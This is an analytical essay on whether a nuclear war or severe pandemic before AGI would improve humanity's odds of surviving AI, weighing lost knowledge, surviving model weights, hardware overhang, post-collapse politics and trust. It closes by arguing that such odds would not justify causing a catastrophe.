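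Arepo accepts that this would help, but he thinks the benefit is small and temporary. Much of the metal people have refined would corrode into thin dust within about 500 years. Some metal is also lost each time it is recycled, so a couple of centuries of industrial reuse might use up most of any particular supply. Fuel is harder to replace than metal because nobody can salvage burned coal. Survivors could use wood, water and wind, but they would need other equipment to get much industrial power from them.

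How much resource depletion would slow recovery depends on how long the collapse lasts. It would matter little after a few decades, because most of the scrap would still be there. After several centuries, most of the scrap would be gone, and the survivors' descendants would still face harder mining. Depletion is therefore mainly a concern for the longest setbacks, which are also the most likely to outlast any memory of why earlier generations feared AI.

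## What survivors would inherit: AI methods, hardware and safety research

If a shock cut world output to its 1986 level, survivors would have at best the industry of that time, but they would know that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, can produce capable AI. In 1986 nobody knew whether they could, and many good researchers thought they couldn't.

Survivors would know, for instance, that people came close to AGI by training very large neural networks to predict the next word of a text, then rewarding them for good answers, using as many chips as they could afford. Millions of people have heard some version of this. It leaves out almost everything an engineer needs, but it would spare survivors decades of work on approaches that failed. A shock that set the economy back forty years would therefore set AI research back by less.

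Safety research has no such summary. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so survivors could not inherit a method that works or even the knowledge that one exists. They would inherit some partial methods and a long debate about whether those methods work.

In a draft on repeated attempts at AGI, MacAskill asks how much alignment knowledge would survive a collapse. One commenter thought he should compare the loss of that knowledge with the loss of knowledge about how to build powerful AI. Survivors who forget both may be no worse prepared than people are today, but they are in much more trouble if they forget only the alignment knowledge.

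### Four ways the losses could fall

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose AGI takes 100 units of capability work, of which 80 are done, and making it safe takes 100 units of safety work, of which 20 are done. Each year, people do 4 more units of capability work and 2 more of safety work. Without a shock, AGI arrives in five years, with 30 units of safety work done. Now suppose a shock stops both kinds of work, and both resume at the old pace after the world recovers.

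| What survivors forget | Years from recovery to AGI | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 30 units |
| Capability knowledge only | 25 | 70 units |
| Safety knowledge only | 5 | 10 units |
| Both | 25 | 50 units |

Survivors who forget nothing end up in the same position as they would have without the shock, unless someone does safety research during the recovery. Even half a unit of safety research a year for forty years would raise their total from 30 units to 50.

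In this example, forgetting everything is better than forgetting nothing because the example assumes that capability and safety research start evenly the second time. The first time, capability research had a long head start. If survivors again neglected safety until AI was well advanced, they would reach AGI with about 30 units of safety research, as before.

The table also counts a year of safety research as equally useful however much researchers know about AI, which is doubtful. The commenter who proposed the comparison later wondered whether keeping capability knowledge might be better after all, because safety researchers need capable models to study. The commenter thought keeping this knowledge might even matter more than keeping the safety research if computing power is what limits progress in the rerun.

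Survivors who knew the methods but had few chips could train small models early and study them for years while the chip industry grew. Survivors who had forgotten the methods might rediscover them only when chips were plentiful, and then go from small models to dangerous ones very quickly. How much the early years would help depends on how much people could learn from small models, so forgetting how to build AI is not clearly an advantage. Remembering how to build AI but forgetting the safety research would be bad either way.

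### Why safety research might not last

MacAskill expects a collapsed civilisation to lose almost all of its alignment knowledge unless people act beforehand to save it. He is considering a longer setback, but much of what he describes would begin within a few years of any collapse.

Most alignment research exists only as digital files. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, so consumer drives may start to lose data after a few years unpowered. Magnetic hard drives keep data longer, but after decades of disuse they often need repair in a clean room before they will run.

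The files of an AI model can also outlast every machine able to use them. Running an old model takes working chips, the right operating system and other software, some of which must contact a company's server to start. MacAskill expects survivors to find data centres full of computers that no longer work after decades without maintenance.

Some AI skills have never been written down, such as knowing which training tricks work or how to interpret a model's puzzling behaviour. Hundreds of millions of people can grow food, but very few do alignment research. If there were 1,000 alignment researchers and they died at the same rate as everyone else, a shock that killed 90% of humanity would leave 100, most of them busy trying to stay alive. If recovery took forty years, a researcher who was 35 at the time of the shock would be 75 by the end of it, so the skill would last only if someone had trained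 successors.

Nearly all of this also applies to capability knowledge. Files of AI models decay as fast as files of safety papers, and few people know how to train the largest models. AI companies publish less of what they know than safety researchers do. But universities around the world teach the basic methods of machine learning, and far more people have used them. MacAskill gives good reasons to expect both kinds of knowledge to shrink, but doesn't show that safety knowledge would shrink more.

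Several readers of his draft thought he was too pessimistic about whether the files would survive. One pointed out that copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing, so the papers can outlive any particular drive. The copying would stop only if a disaster halted production of computers and flash drives for longer than the existing ones last. That is quite possible in a worldwide collapse, but much less likely if a few countries still have electricity.

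Another reader doubted that civilisation would struggle for lack of today's key insights. This reader argued that people have books, and that the most important algorithmic ideas in AI would fit in a small one, though applying them would take a lot of work. But those ideas are largely about how to build AI. If that book survived and the safety papers did not, survivors would have the worst of the four combinations.

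Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, expects survivors to work hard to recover old knowledge, even deciphering old hard drives. Historians would be fascinated, but investors would have a stronger motive. Many of today's richest people got rich by seeing early that a technology would matter, and an earlier civilisation's records would show which technologies had mattered. Putz offers this as a reason for optimism about recovering alignment knowledge. But the desire to profit would lead people to read the papers on AI capabilities first, and Putz says that investment in AI might come earlier the second time and progress might be even faster.

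The law professor Peter Salib distinguishes between preserving alignment knowledge and rediscovering it. Some of today's alignment methods closely resemble methods for making AI capable. For example, rewarding a model for answers that people approve of makes it both more useful and better behaved. So a society that rediscovered how to build AI would probably rediscover how to align it at about the same time. Salib thinks that the easier alignment is, the more likely this is.

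That is a good answer to MacAskill's worry about having to align a superintelligence twice. It gives much less support to the claim that a shock would improve the odds, because extra time can help only if alignment is hard, and if it is hard, survivors can't count on solving it along the way.

### Would today's AI models survive?

Survivors may also inherit trained AI models. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep their weights secret, but others publish them. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models and run it without the company's help, and the downloaded copies would still work if the company went bankrupt or its data centres burned down.

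Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that on its index of general ability they had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. As of 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

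The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests may overstate it if the outside firms that host the models run them badly. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that the usual comparisons test models without the coding tools that developers trained them to use. These corrections hardly matter for a shock that lasts decades, because even double the longest of these lags is little more than a year.

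The number of copies is harder to estimate. Open models are heavily used, but that doesn't prove that copies are widespread, because a firm can use an open model in somebody else's data centre without keeping a copy. Mozilla found that 57% of large enterprises use open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. In June 2026, the five models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, all had open weights.

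Even a modest number of copies might be enough. If there were 1,000 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance of losing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. The real chance is higher, because drives of the same kind tend to fail at about the same age. If the collapse lasted decades, someone would have to keep moving the files to new drives.

Running the models would be much harder than storing them. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But Tom's Hardware reports that running it takes at least eight high-end AI chips, and Mozilla's report lists a set-up with 64 or more. Smaller models need less hardware but are weaker. The best model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scores about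 23 points below.

Present AI systems would keep working after a regional war or a pandemic that spared the data centres. If a collapse ended chip production, survivors could use these systems only until the remaining chips wore out, and would then have to rebuild part of the chip industry to run them again. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a recovering society could have AI of 2026 quality well before it could train such a model itself.

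If model weights survive, they weaken one of the main arguments that a shock would help. A commenter on the proposal *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* was "increasingly inclined to think" that a shock lasting decades might be one of humanity's few remaining ways to survive AGI, mainly because AI work needs much more capital than alignment work. But with the weights intact, nobody would have to pay to train existing models again. Survivors would still need a lot of capital to build better models, especially because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted comes with a full account of its training data.

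Old models might also be useful to safety researchers, who could study them or have them do some of the research. If the shock comes when AGI is very near, survivors would inherit models better suited to both uses, but they would also have much less work left to do to reach AGI.

### Does a shock create a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is computing power beyond what current AI methods use. It builds up when AI research stops but chips keep improving, and it lets AI progress jump when research resumes.

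Suppose the largest AI project uses 100 units of computing power, AGI needs 1,000, and the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years. If the project continues on a fixed budget, it reaches 200 units after two years, 400 after four and 800 after six, and passes 1,000 in the seventh year. Researchers can study each generation before they build the next.

If all AI training stops for ten years while chip makers carry on, the same budget will then buy 3,200 units. The first project to resume, even with only a third of the old budget, could go from 100 units to more than 1,000 without building anything in between.

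McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an overhang would make AGI more dangerous for this reason. When more groups can afford to build it, they race harder and have more trouble reaching agreements. Small groups may be unable to afford a safety team, and inspectors are less likely to notice them than a large company. In the worst case he considers, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

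If a pause stops only AI training, chip makers can keep making chips. A nuclear war or pandemic might stop them too, so whether it creates an overhang depends on what it destroys. If a pandemic killed half of an AI company's customers but left its data centres intact, the chips that had served those customers would be free for training. That would create an immediate overhang, provided enough staff survived to use the chips.

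If a nuclear war broke the chip industry, any overhang it created would shrink over time because nobody could replace failed chips. If half of the surviving chips failed every five years, fewer than 2% would still work after thirty years, and the overhang would be gone. The shocks most likely to leave an overhang are therefore the milder ones, which would give safety research the least extra time.

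An overhang could still build up during the recovery. Survivors would probably rebuild the chip industry first to supply computers to hospitals, banks and armies. If nobody trained large AI models in the meantime, because survivors had banned the work or forgotten how to do it, the computing power available to anyone who later took up the old methods would keep growing.

Better AI methods would have a similar effect. Suppose a few researchers with old computers made AI training ten times as efficient during a forty-year recovery. AGI would then need only a tenth as many chips, and people could build it before the economy had fully recovered. The delay would be shorter, and part of its benefit would be lost unless researchers had made comparable progress on safety in those years.

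### Saving the safety research on purpose

People could make the worst combination less likely by preserving alignment research now. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* suggests sending "alignment backup kits" around the world and giving small grants to people who store them securely. It also compares several ways of storing the material.

| Medium | Estimated lifetime | What a reader would need |
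|---|---|---|
| CDs | Perhaps 50 years | A computer with a working disc drive |
| Paper | Over 500 years in good conditions | Only the ability to read |
| DOTS, a very stable tape | 200 to over 2,000 years | Nothing special for printed text, a computer for digital files |
| Arctic World Archive | Over 1,000 years | Access to the archive |
| Project Silica, Microsoft's glass storage | Over 10,000 years | Very advanced equipment |

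Paper is probably the best storage medium for a setback of decades, since it lasts long enough and needs no equipment to read. Glass can last 10,000 years but is of little use to survivors who can't build a machine to read it. MacAskill also recommends paper, along with microfilm, for a similar reason.

Besides storage, the proposal calls for buying land far from large cities, partly settling it before any disaster, and listing alignment researchers to bring there in an emergency. Farming or fishing would have to produce enough surplus food for some residents to spend most of their time on research. The settlement would need firm rules about whom to admit, because everyone could starve if it took in too many people.

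One commenter thought keeping the experts alive might matter as much as keeping their papers, since newcomers can't easily pick up intuitions that took years to develop. Havens for these experts would also preserve a little of the serial time that Yudkowsky believed safety research needs. But havens would be expensive, and another commenter warned that the public might see researchers in a refuge for selected people as the villains of a disaster film.

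An archive is much cheaper, and it makes sense whether or not a shock would improve humanity's odds. Deciding what to put in it is harder. Safety papers often explain how AI systems work, and a commenter on another proposal of this kind warned that an unselective record of today's knowledge could lead the next civilisation into the same catastrophe. Archivists could leave out the most useful capability research, but survivors could still get it if anyone else had saved a copy. Companies have already published the weights of models that trail the frontier by months.

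## Whether the society that rebuilds would be more careful

Extra years help only if people use them well, so whether a nuclear war or severe pandemic would improve humanity's odds of surviving AGI depends heavily on the kind of society left behind. Even if they inherited the same AI methods and safety papers, one society might test each system for years, admit outside inspectors and agree on limits with its neighbours, while another might trust nobody and build as fast as it could.

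*Odds of recovering values after collapse* separates the recovery of technology from the recovery of political systems and values, because technology could recover without them. It counts democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as good, and totalitarianism as bad. That list is only a rough guide to how safely people would build AGI. Most of the leading AI companies are in a democracy, yet people who are tempted by the claim that a catastrophe could improve humanity's odds think those companies are heading for disaster. Trust between rivals, patience and a willingness to accept inspection may matter more for AI than elections do.

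### Regression to the mean

Nick Beckstead argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that a severe catastrophe could send civilisation down a worse path even if humanity survived. Social progress might stall or reverse, and authoritarian states might gain power relative to open societies, especially if the disaster hit the most important regions hardest. Open Philanthropy published the same essay to explain why it works on lesser catastrophes as well as extinction. Beckstead contrasted his argument with a view he associated partly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. On that view, humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction and have much the same long-term prospects.

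MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, shares Beckstead's worry. He thinks the world could easily have ended up less democratic than it is today, and probably would if history were rerun. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, gives some support to the point about democracy. He traces modern democratic institutions to Anglo-American practices that developed over a long period, as much because of circumstance as through any natural evolution.

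MacAskill's argument about democracy relies on regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Applied to AI, it needs three quantities. Let p be the AI risk in present society, m the average risk across all the societies that might reach AGI, and k the share of our difference from the average that lasts through the shock. The expected risk in the rerun is then

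p2 = m + k × (p − m)

MacAskill's illustration uses an AI risk of 5% now and 20% in the rerun. The formula gives the same 20% if the average risk is 20% and none of our advantage lasts. If half of it lasts, the rerun risk is 12.5%. With the earlier illustrative risks of 2% from the shock itself and 5% from other dangers during the delay, a shock before AGI would cut humanity's chance of survival from 95% to about 74% if none of the advantage lasts, or about 81% if half does.

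For a pessimist, the same reasoning can imply that a shock would improve the odds. Suppose AI risk is 90% today because of an unusually reckless race, the average society would face 60%, and half of that difference carries over to the society that rebuilds. The rerun risk is then 75%, and a shock raises the chance of survival from 10% to about 23%. But if the average is also 90%, because alignment is too hard for almost any society, rebuilding doesn't lower the risk. The argument therefore requires the pessimist to attribute the risk more to the people building AGI than to the difficulty of alignment.

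It is hard to judge whether present society is better or worse than average. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, points out that people judge their own age by values they learned from it, and that Romans were probably proud of their moral progress too. He still thinks the direct evidence of moral progress is strong enough to overcome this concern. He also suggests, less confidently, that people in a world without democracies would probably never ask how common democracies are, so the fact that people do ask is some evidence that our history is unusually democratic.

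A commenter on MacAskill's draft about repeated attempts at AGI gave a different reason to expect a decline. A world government would probably prevent many global catastrophes, so the societies that suffer them are more likely to be free and decentralised. Another commenter came close to directly denying the odds claim. They thought a big war would set AI back but make culture worse, and they were more pessimistic about AI developed after such a war than about AI developed without one.

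MacAskill said in the same discussion that others had challenged his view of post-catastrophe values and that he didn't think the case for it was very strong. He admitted that people have obvious reasons to be biased in favour of their own society. He was also unsure whether a catastrophe short of extinction would make a later existential catastrophe more or less likely. His 20% illustrates the arithmetic, and he gives no evidence for the number.

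### Whether democracies would survive

OscarD concludes that democracies would survive a large nuclear war disproportionately well. Those in North America and Europe would be among the main targets, but he expects China, Russia, much of Africa and the Middle East to suffer badly too. He thinks the least affected places would be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. They are far from the likely targets, the sea keeps their coasts milder, and many of them grow more food than they eat.

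He got this list partly by asking AI language models, but other evidence supports some of it. He cites a study that names Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the countries most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight, and Australia could still feed itself in the largest war that Xia and her colleagues modelled. The evidence that the countries on his list would stay democratic is weaker. Argentina had a military government until 1983 and Chile until 1990, and most South Africans could not vote until 1994. Famine abroad, refugees and a collapse in trade would strain every country on the list. Australia and New Zealand have only about 33 million people between them, so other countries might well be the first to rebuild an advanced chip industry.

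Even if every surviving democracy fell, new ones might appear. OscarD estimated how often democracy has arisen independently by having the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each for how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. He quickly checked the borderline cases by hand and counted about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of north-eastern North America, and Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico.

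Suppose, for illustration, that each independent society after a collapse had a 4 in 74 chance of inventing democracy. Among 36 such societies, the chance that at least one did so would be about 86%, but on average only about two would. The outcome for AI would depend on whether one of those democracies was also the society that rebuilt AGI.

The count can't really support that calculation. An AI model chose and scored the civilisations, major civilisations are not a random sample of societies, and people can disagree about what makes a democracy independent. OscarD calls the evidence weak. He adds that industrialisation might have led to democracy even without ancient examples, in which case the ancient record would understate the chances of democracy.

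In a more careful comparison, *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, archaeologist Gary Feinman, David Stasavage and colleagues (2026) scored 31 past states and cities, some at more than one date, giving 40 cases. They used physical and written evidence of who held power and who could take part, such as the size of palaces, monuments to rulers and open spaces where people could gather. On average, the European cases were no more democratic than those in Asia or the Americas. Feinman said in a Field Museum announcement (2026) that some societies outside Europe were as democratic as Athens and Rome.

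OscarD's four origins may therefore be too few, at least if democracy includes sharing power without elections. But the archaeologists chose cases that were well documented and familiar to their team, so the proportion of democracies in their sample isn't an estimate of how often democracy arises. How autocratic some places were, including Rome, also changed over time.

The archaeologists found that the way a state's rulers paid for government accounted for about 54% of the variation in how autocratic it was, while its population accounted for only about 11%. Rulers who relied on mines, trade routes, estates or plunder tended to be more autocratic than those who depended on taxing ordinary people, perhaps because taxpayers could bargain for a say in government. After a nuclear war, the most valuable things might be grain stores, fuel depots, ports and scrap metal, all of which a small armed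 group could control. If the ancient pattern held, early governments would tend to be autocratic and might become less so as farming and trade recovered. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and none of the cases involved the fall of an industrial civilisation.

OscarD also argues that democracies would be more likely to win the race to reindustrialise, because inclusive institutions support long-run growth. In a study of 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% over the following 25 years, which is less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. A dictatorship that kept its power stations could easily stay ahead of a democracy that had lost them. In an older forum discussion, one participant worried that democracies and market economies might lose out if most countries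 emerged from a disaster with intact industry and Soviet-style governments, but took some comfort that democracies and markets first arose in a world that had neither.

Democracies may also recover better because of how they govern. *Democracy and resilience* (2023) reviews work by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who studied how societies coped with a volcanic winter in the sixth century as a guide to surviving a fairly small nuclear war. *Democratic Resilience*, from the same series of reviews, reports that societies with wider participation tended to recover better from major disasters, and that democracies have generally handled recent crises better than other governments. But recent democracies have mostly been rich and could draw on help from abroad.

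Good values might recover too late to influence AGI. Denkenberger, replying to OscarD, warned that a worldwide totalitarian government might become permanent, and that even temporarily worse values could shape the goals people gave to AGI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes how values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed when AGI arrives. If survivors and their descendants took 60 years to build AGI but needed 150 to restore an open society, they might never restore it.

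### What war and disease do to trust

OscarD thinks ruthless people might survive the first months after a nuclear war by looting. He expects cooperative communities to do better over several years, and he leans towards thinking that cooperative people would fare better overall. Researchers have tested part of this by comparing people who saw more violence in wars with similar people who saw less.

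The economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 such studies, covering more than 40 countries, in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016). People who had experienced more violence tended to join more community organizations and to be more generous in experiments. The reviewers thought people might direct this extra cooperation mainly toward their own group, in which case it would do little for peace between groups.

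In an earlier study, Bauer and three colleagues asked children in Georgia, six months after the 2008 war with Russia, and people in Sierra Leone, several years after its civil war, to divide rewards with anonymous partners. Those most affected by war divided the rewards more equally with their own group but not with outsiders. The effect appeared in people who had lived through the war between the ages of about 7 and 20. If AGI returned 40 years after a shock, people who were that age during the shock would be about 47 to 60, old enough to be running governments and companies.

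Cooperation at home and distrust of other countries would be a bad combination for AI safety. The cooperation might help a country rebuild its industry, while the distrust might make its leaders unwilling to let a rival inspect the AI they were building. Another worrying finding comes from Burundi, where Maarten Voors and colleagues studied about 300 people in 35 communities. Those exposed to more violence gave more to their neighbours, but they also took bigger gambles and were less willing to wait for rewards.

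War can also damage trust between neighbours. Alessandra Cassar, Pauline Grosjean and Sam Whitt ran experiments with 426 people in Tajikistan more than a decade after its civil war, in which people from the same community had often been on opposite sides. Those who had suffered more from the fighting trusted people in their community less and were less willing to trade with strangers. Fighting among hungry survivors might therefore divide communities, even though a war between distant countries might bring them together.

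Arnstein Aassve and colleagues compared Americans whose ancestors emigrated before the 1918 influenza pandemic with those whose ancestors emigrated after it. Among descendants of the later emigrants, each extra death per thousand people in the country of origin was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share who trusted others. This suggests that parents can pass distrust on to children who never experienced the disease. The estimate can't be used to predict the effect of a far worse pandemic, because at the same rate, one that killed a tenth of the population would lower trust by 140 percentage points, which is impossible.

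Disease and hunger may also make people more willing to accept authoritarian rule. Damian Murray, Mark Schaller and Peter Suedfeld found that countries with more infectious disease had more people with authoritarian attitudes. In a separate sample of small traditional societies, disease and famine each predicted more authoritarian government. During COVID-19, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries and found that many would give up civil liberties for better public health. The people most worried about their health were the most willing, but overall willingness fell as the pandemic went on.

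None of these studies covers a disaster that struck every country at once. Burundi and Sierra Leone received foreign aid, and the descendants of influenza survivors grew up in a rich country. The studies give some reason to expect close local communities after a shock, but little reason to expect the trust between rival states that developing AGI safely might require.

### Whether disaster teaches caution

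A defender of the odds claim can accept all this and still hope that survivors would learn from the disaster. One commenter on MacAskill's draft suggested that people rebuilding their institutions could see which earlier ones had failed and escape arrangements that had survived only because too many people depended on them. The wars and crises of the twentieth century provide mixed evidence for this.

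| Event | What governments agreed afterwards | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | League of Nations, 1920, and a ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, 1925 | A second world war began in 1939 |
| Second World War and the first atomic bombs | United Nations, 1945 | Talks on international control of atomic weapons failed, and an arms race followed |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 | Underground tests continued, and the world's arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s |

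Deudney (2024) observes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that nuclear weapons have been central to world politics and to thinking about humanity's future since 1945. That attention did not quickly bring the weapons under control. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international agency authority over atomic energy, but the Soviet Union did not trust the plan. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

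The missile crisis may have taught caution better than a nuclear war would have. It killed very few people, and the frightened leaders still had working governments, experienced diplomats and an opponent who answered their letters. Survivors of a nuclear war would have a stronger reason to want an agreement, but they might not have governments capable of making and enforcing one.

Japan is the best example of a country that became more careful after a catastrophe. Its 1947 constitution renounces war, and it has never built nuclear weapons, although it has had the technical ability for decades. But American occupiers drafted most of that constitution, and the United States promised to defend Japan, which made restraint less risky. After a worldwide catastrophe, there might be no rich and stable country left to provide that kind of help.

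Pandemics are a closer test of how long the lessons of a disaster last. MacAskill doubts that the 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 50 million people, left the world better prepared for COVID-19. A commenter replied that the world probably responded better than it would have without earlier pandemics, citing how quickly scientists developed vaccines.

Both are partly right, because people forgot some lessons and recorded others. Scientists had working vaccines within a year of discovering the COVID-19 virus, partly because they had studied related viruses after the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004 and the discovery of MERS in 2012. These much smaller outbreaks contributed more to the vaccines than the 1918 flu pandemic did. But in 2007 the historian Howard Markel and colleagues used records from 43 American cities in 1918 and 1919 to show that cities that closed schools and banned gatherings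 earlier and for longer had fewer deaths. Such research influenced American pandemic plans almost 90 years after the pandemic.

A small disaster can prepare a country for a larger one. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government made it easier to approve new tests and trace infected people in an emergency. It used those powers within weeks of COVID-19's arrival. It helped that the outbreak was recent, the disease was similar, and the country was still rich enough to act on the lesson. A society rebuilding from a nuclear war decades before AGI would have none of these advantages.

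Even a recent disaster of the right kind may not make people more careful. MacAskill thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and is in some ways worse off. Pandemics have become more politically divisive, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD agrees with him that a catastrophe would probably have little value as a warning, and that it might instead make countries more suspicious of one another.

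### What survivors would learn about AI

Survivors of a nuclear war over territory would learn about the dangers of nuclear weapons and failed diplomacy, but the war would give them no evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep the goals its makers intended. They might still conclude more generally that civilisation can fall and that people can lose control of powerful technology, and might then regulate every dangerous technology more strictly, including AI.

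Survivors of a nuclear war could just as reasonably draw the opposite lesson. After watching human leaders destroy most of the world, they might agree with Macías that humans need a superhuman adviser to keep the peace. A pandemic could have similar effects, but if it came from a laboratory, people might instead become warier of research in general.

Survivors of a shock before AGI would at least know that an earlier society had nearly built it and that many of its experts were afraid. Putz thinks that evidence of an earlier AGI would transform the politics of a second attempt and plausibly make the problem easier. But he was discussing a collapse after AGI, when survivors would have some record of what the system had done. If the shock came first, they would inherit only arguments about what AGI might do, and people who dismissed the danger could still say that it had never done any harm.

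A war over AI would be much harder to ignore, but what survivors learned from it would depend on what they thought had caused it. OscarD gives the example of a country that sabotages a rival's AI project. The sabotage might buy time for safety research, but it could also escalate into war. Survivors might want strict limits on AI if they blamed the race to superintelligence. But if they blamed a panic about AI, they might think safety advocates had started a nuclear war over an imaginary danger.

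In a forum debate about Yudkowsky's call for a halt, one commenter argued that if a nuclear war broke out over alignment, people would come to hate that word even more than they now hate "eugenics", and with better reason. The commenter also doubted that countries would find it easier to cooperate afterwards, and complained that some people treated nuclear war as a reset button without considering what would come next. But the commenter also called the aftermath extremely hard to predict.

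The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a small-scale comparison. The American and British governments justified it largely by claiming that Iraq had chemical, biological and possibly nuclear weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. In 2013, when the British government wanted to join strikes on Syria over a chemical attack, Parliament refused by 285 votes to 272, and many members brought up Iraq. The invasion had made people distrust this kind of intelligence and this kind of war without making them approve of chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning those weapons a few weeks after the vote, under the threat of American strikes.

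By analogy, a war to stop an AI project might leave people just as concerned about AI but make it much harder to enforce a halt the next time. That would be a serious loss for people who think humanity can survive only by enforcing one. The reaction would probably be worse if the feared AI had never harmed anyone, because survivors would have seen what the bombs did but would have to trust others' claims that the AI was dangerous.

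A war over AI could also make the technology more attractive to later governments. They would learn from records of the war that a great power had believed superintelligence was important enough to fight a nuclear war over. Some would take this as a reason never to build it, but a government that distrusted its neighbours might want to build it before they did.

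## What the claim would and would not justify

Even if every doubt about recovery, lost research and frightened survivors proved unfounded, and a nuclear war or severe pandemic would raise humanity's chance of surviving AGI, nobody would be justified in causing one. The odds claim is only about what would happen. The main moral theories reject the policy claim, which is about what people should do, even if the odds claim is true. They do so for different reasons, and strict consequentialism rejects it only narrowly.

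When Yudkowsky asked about slower economic growth in 2013, he said he was not proposing to slow the world economy on purpose. He was asking whether a good person who came across opportunities to speed up growth should take or avoid them, and the only step he hesitated over was publishing a few ideas of his own for making countries richer. Forum writers have since said that people should not speculate publicly about deliberately causing a catastrophe.

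### A speculative gain against certain deaths

A shock large enough to delay AI by decades would almost certainly kill hundreds of millions of people, and probably billions. The benefit for surviving AGI is speculative, because it depends on guesses about how dangerous AGI is, how long the delay would last and what the survivors would do with the extra time.

Consequentialism, which judges actions only by their results, is the moral theory most likely to justify a catastrophe that improved humanity's chances of surviving AGI. Its strictest form multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives AGI, and that the catastrophe would kill 5 billion. On this calculation, the catastrophe would be justified if it raised the chance of survival by more than 0.005 percentage points.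 If a pessimist about AGI expected it to raise that chance by several percentage points, the expected number of future lives gained would exceed the deaths by hundreds to one.

But the calculation has to include the chance that the pessimist is wrong. In the pessimist's earlier example, a shock that cut AI risk from 90% to 80% raised humanity's chance of survival from 10% to nearly 19%, after allowing for a 2% risk from the shock itself and a 5% risk from the delay. If AI risk is 10% with or without the shock, the same shock lowers the chance of survival from 90% to about 84%. Someone who thinks the pessimist's estimate is 40% likely to be right and the milder one 60% likely should expect a shock to make survival slightly less likely.

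Many informed people hold the milder view. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity.

A huge future population also makes any added risk of extinction matter more. If a 1 in 20,000 gain in survival is worth 5 billion lives, then an extra 1 in 20,000 chance that the shock itself leads to extinction is as bad as 5 billion deaths. Nobody can estimate the effects of a nuclear war anywhere near that precisely, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the war would do good or harm.

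The people most likely to act on such an estimate would be those who most overestimate the benefits of a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar "winner's curse" in AI development, in which the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. If 100 people consider the question separately, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a catastrophe would help, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong. A person who is convinced when nearly everyone else is not should therefore suspect their own reasoning, especially since nobody could undo a nuclear war.

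### Where the strict view comes under strain

All these replies depend on facts. If someone somehow knew that a shock would work, that humanity would recover and that nothing else could save it, then on a strict expected-value view that person should kill billions of people. The same would follow if the shock raised humanity's chance of survival by only 1 in 10,000.

Shulman and Thornley find a milder version of this problem in one prominent argument for longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. According to this argument, if losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme burdens on people now alive, such as higher taxes and cuts to medical care, for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots", because most people would never accept such a policy and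 a democracy could not keep it in place. An argument that goes too far in justifying those burdens is a poor basis for accepting mass death.

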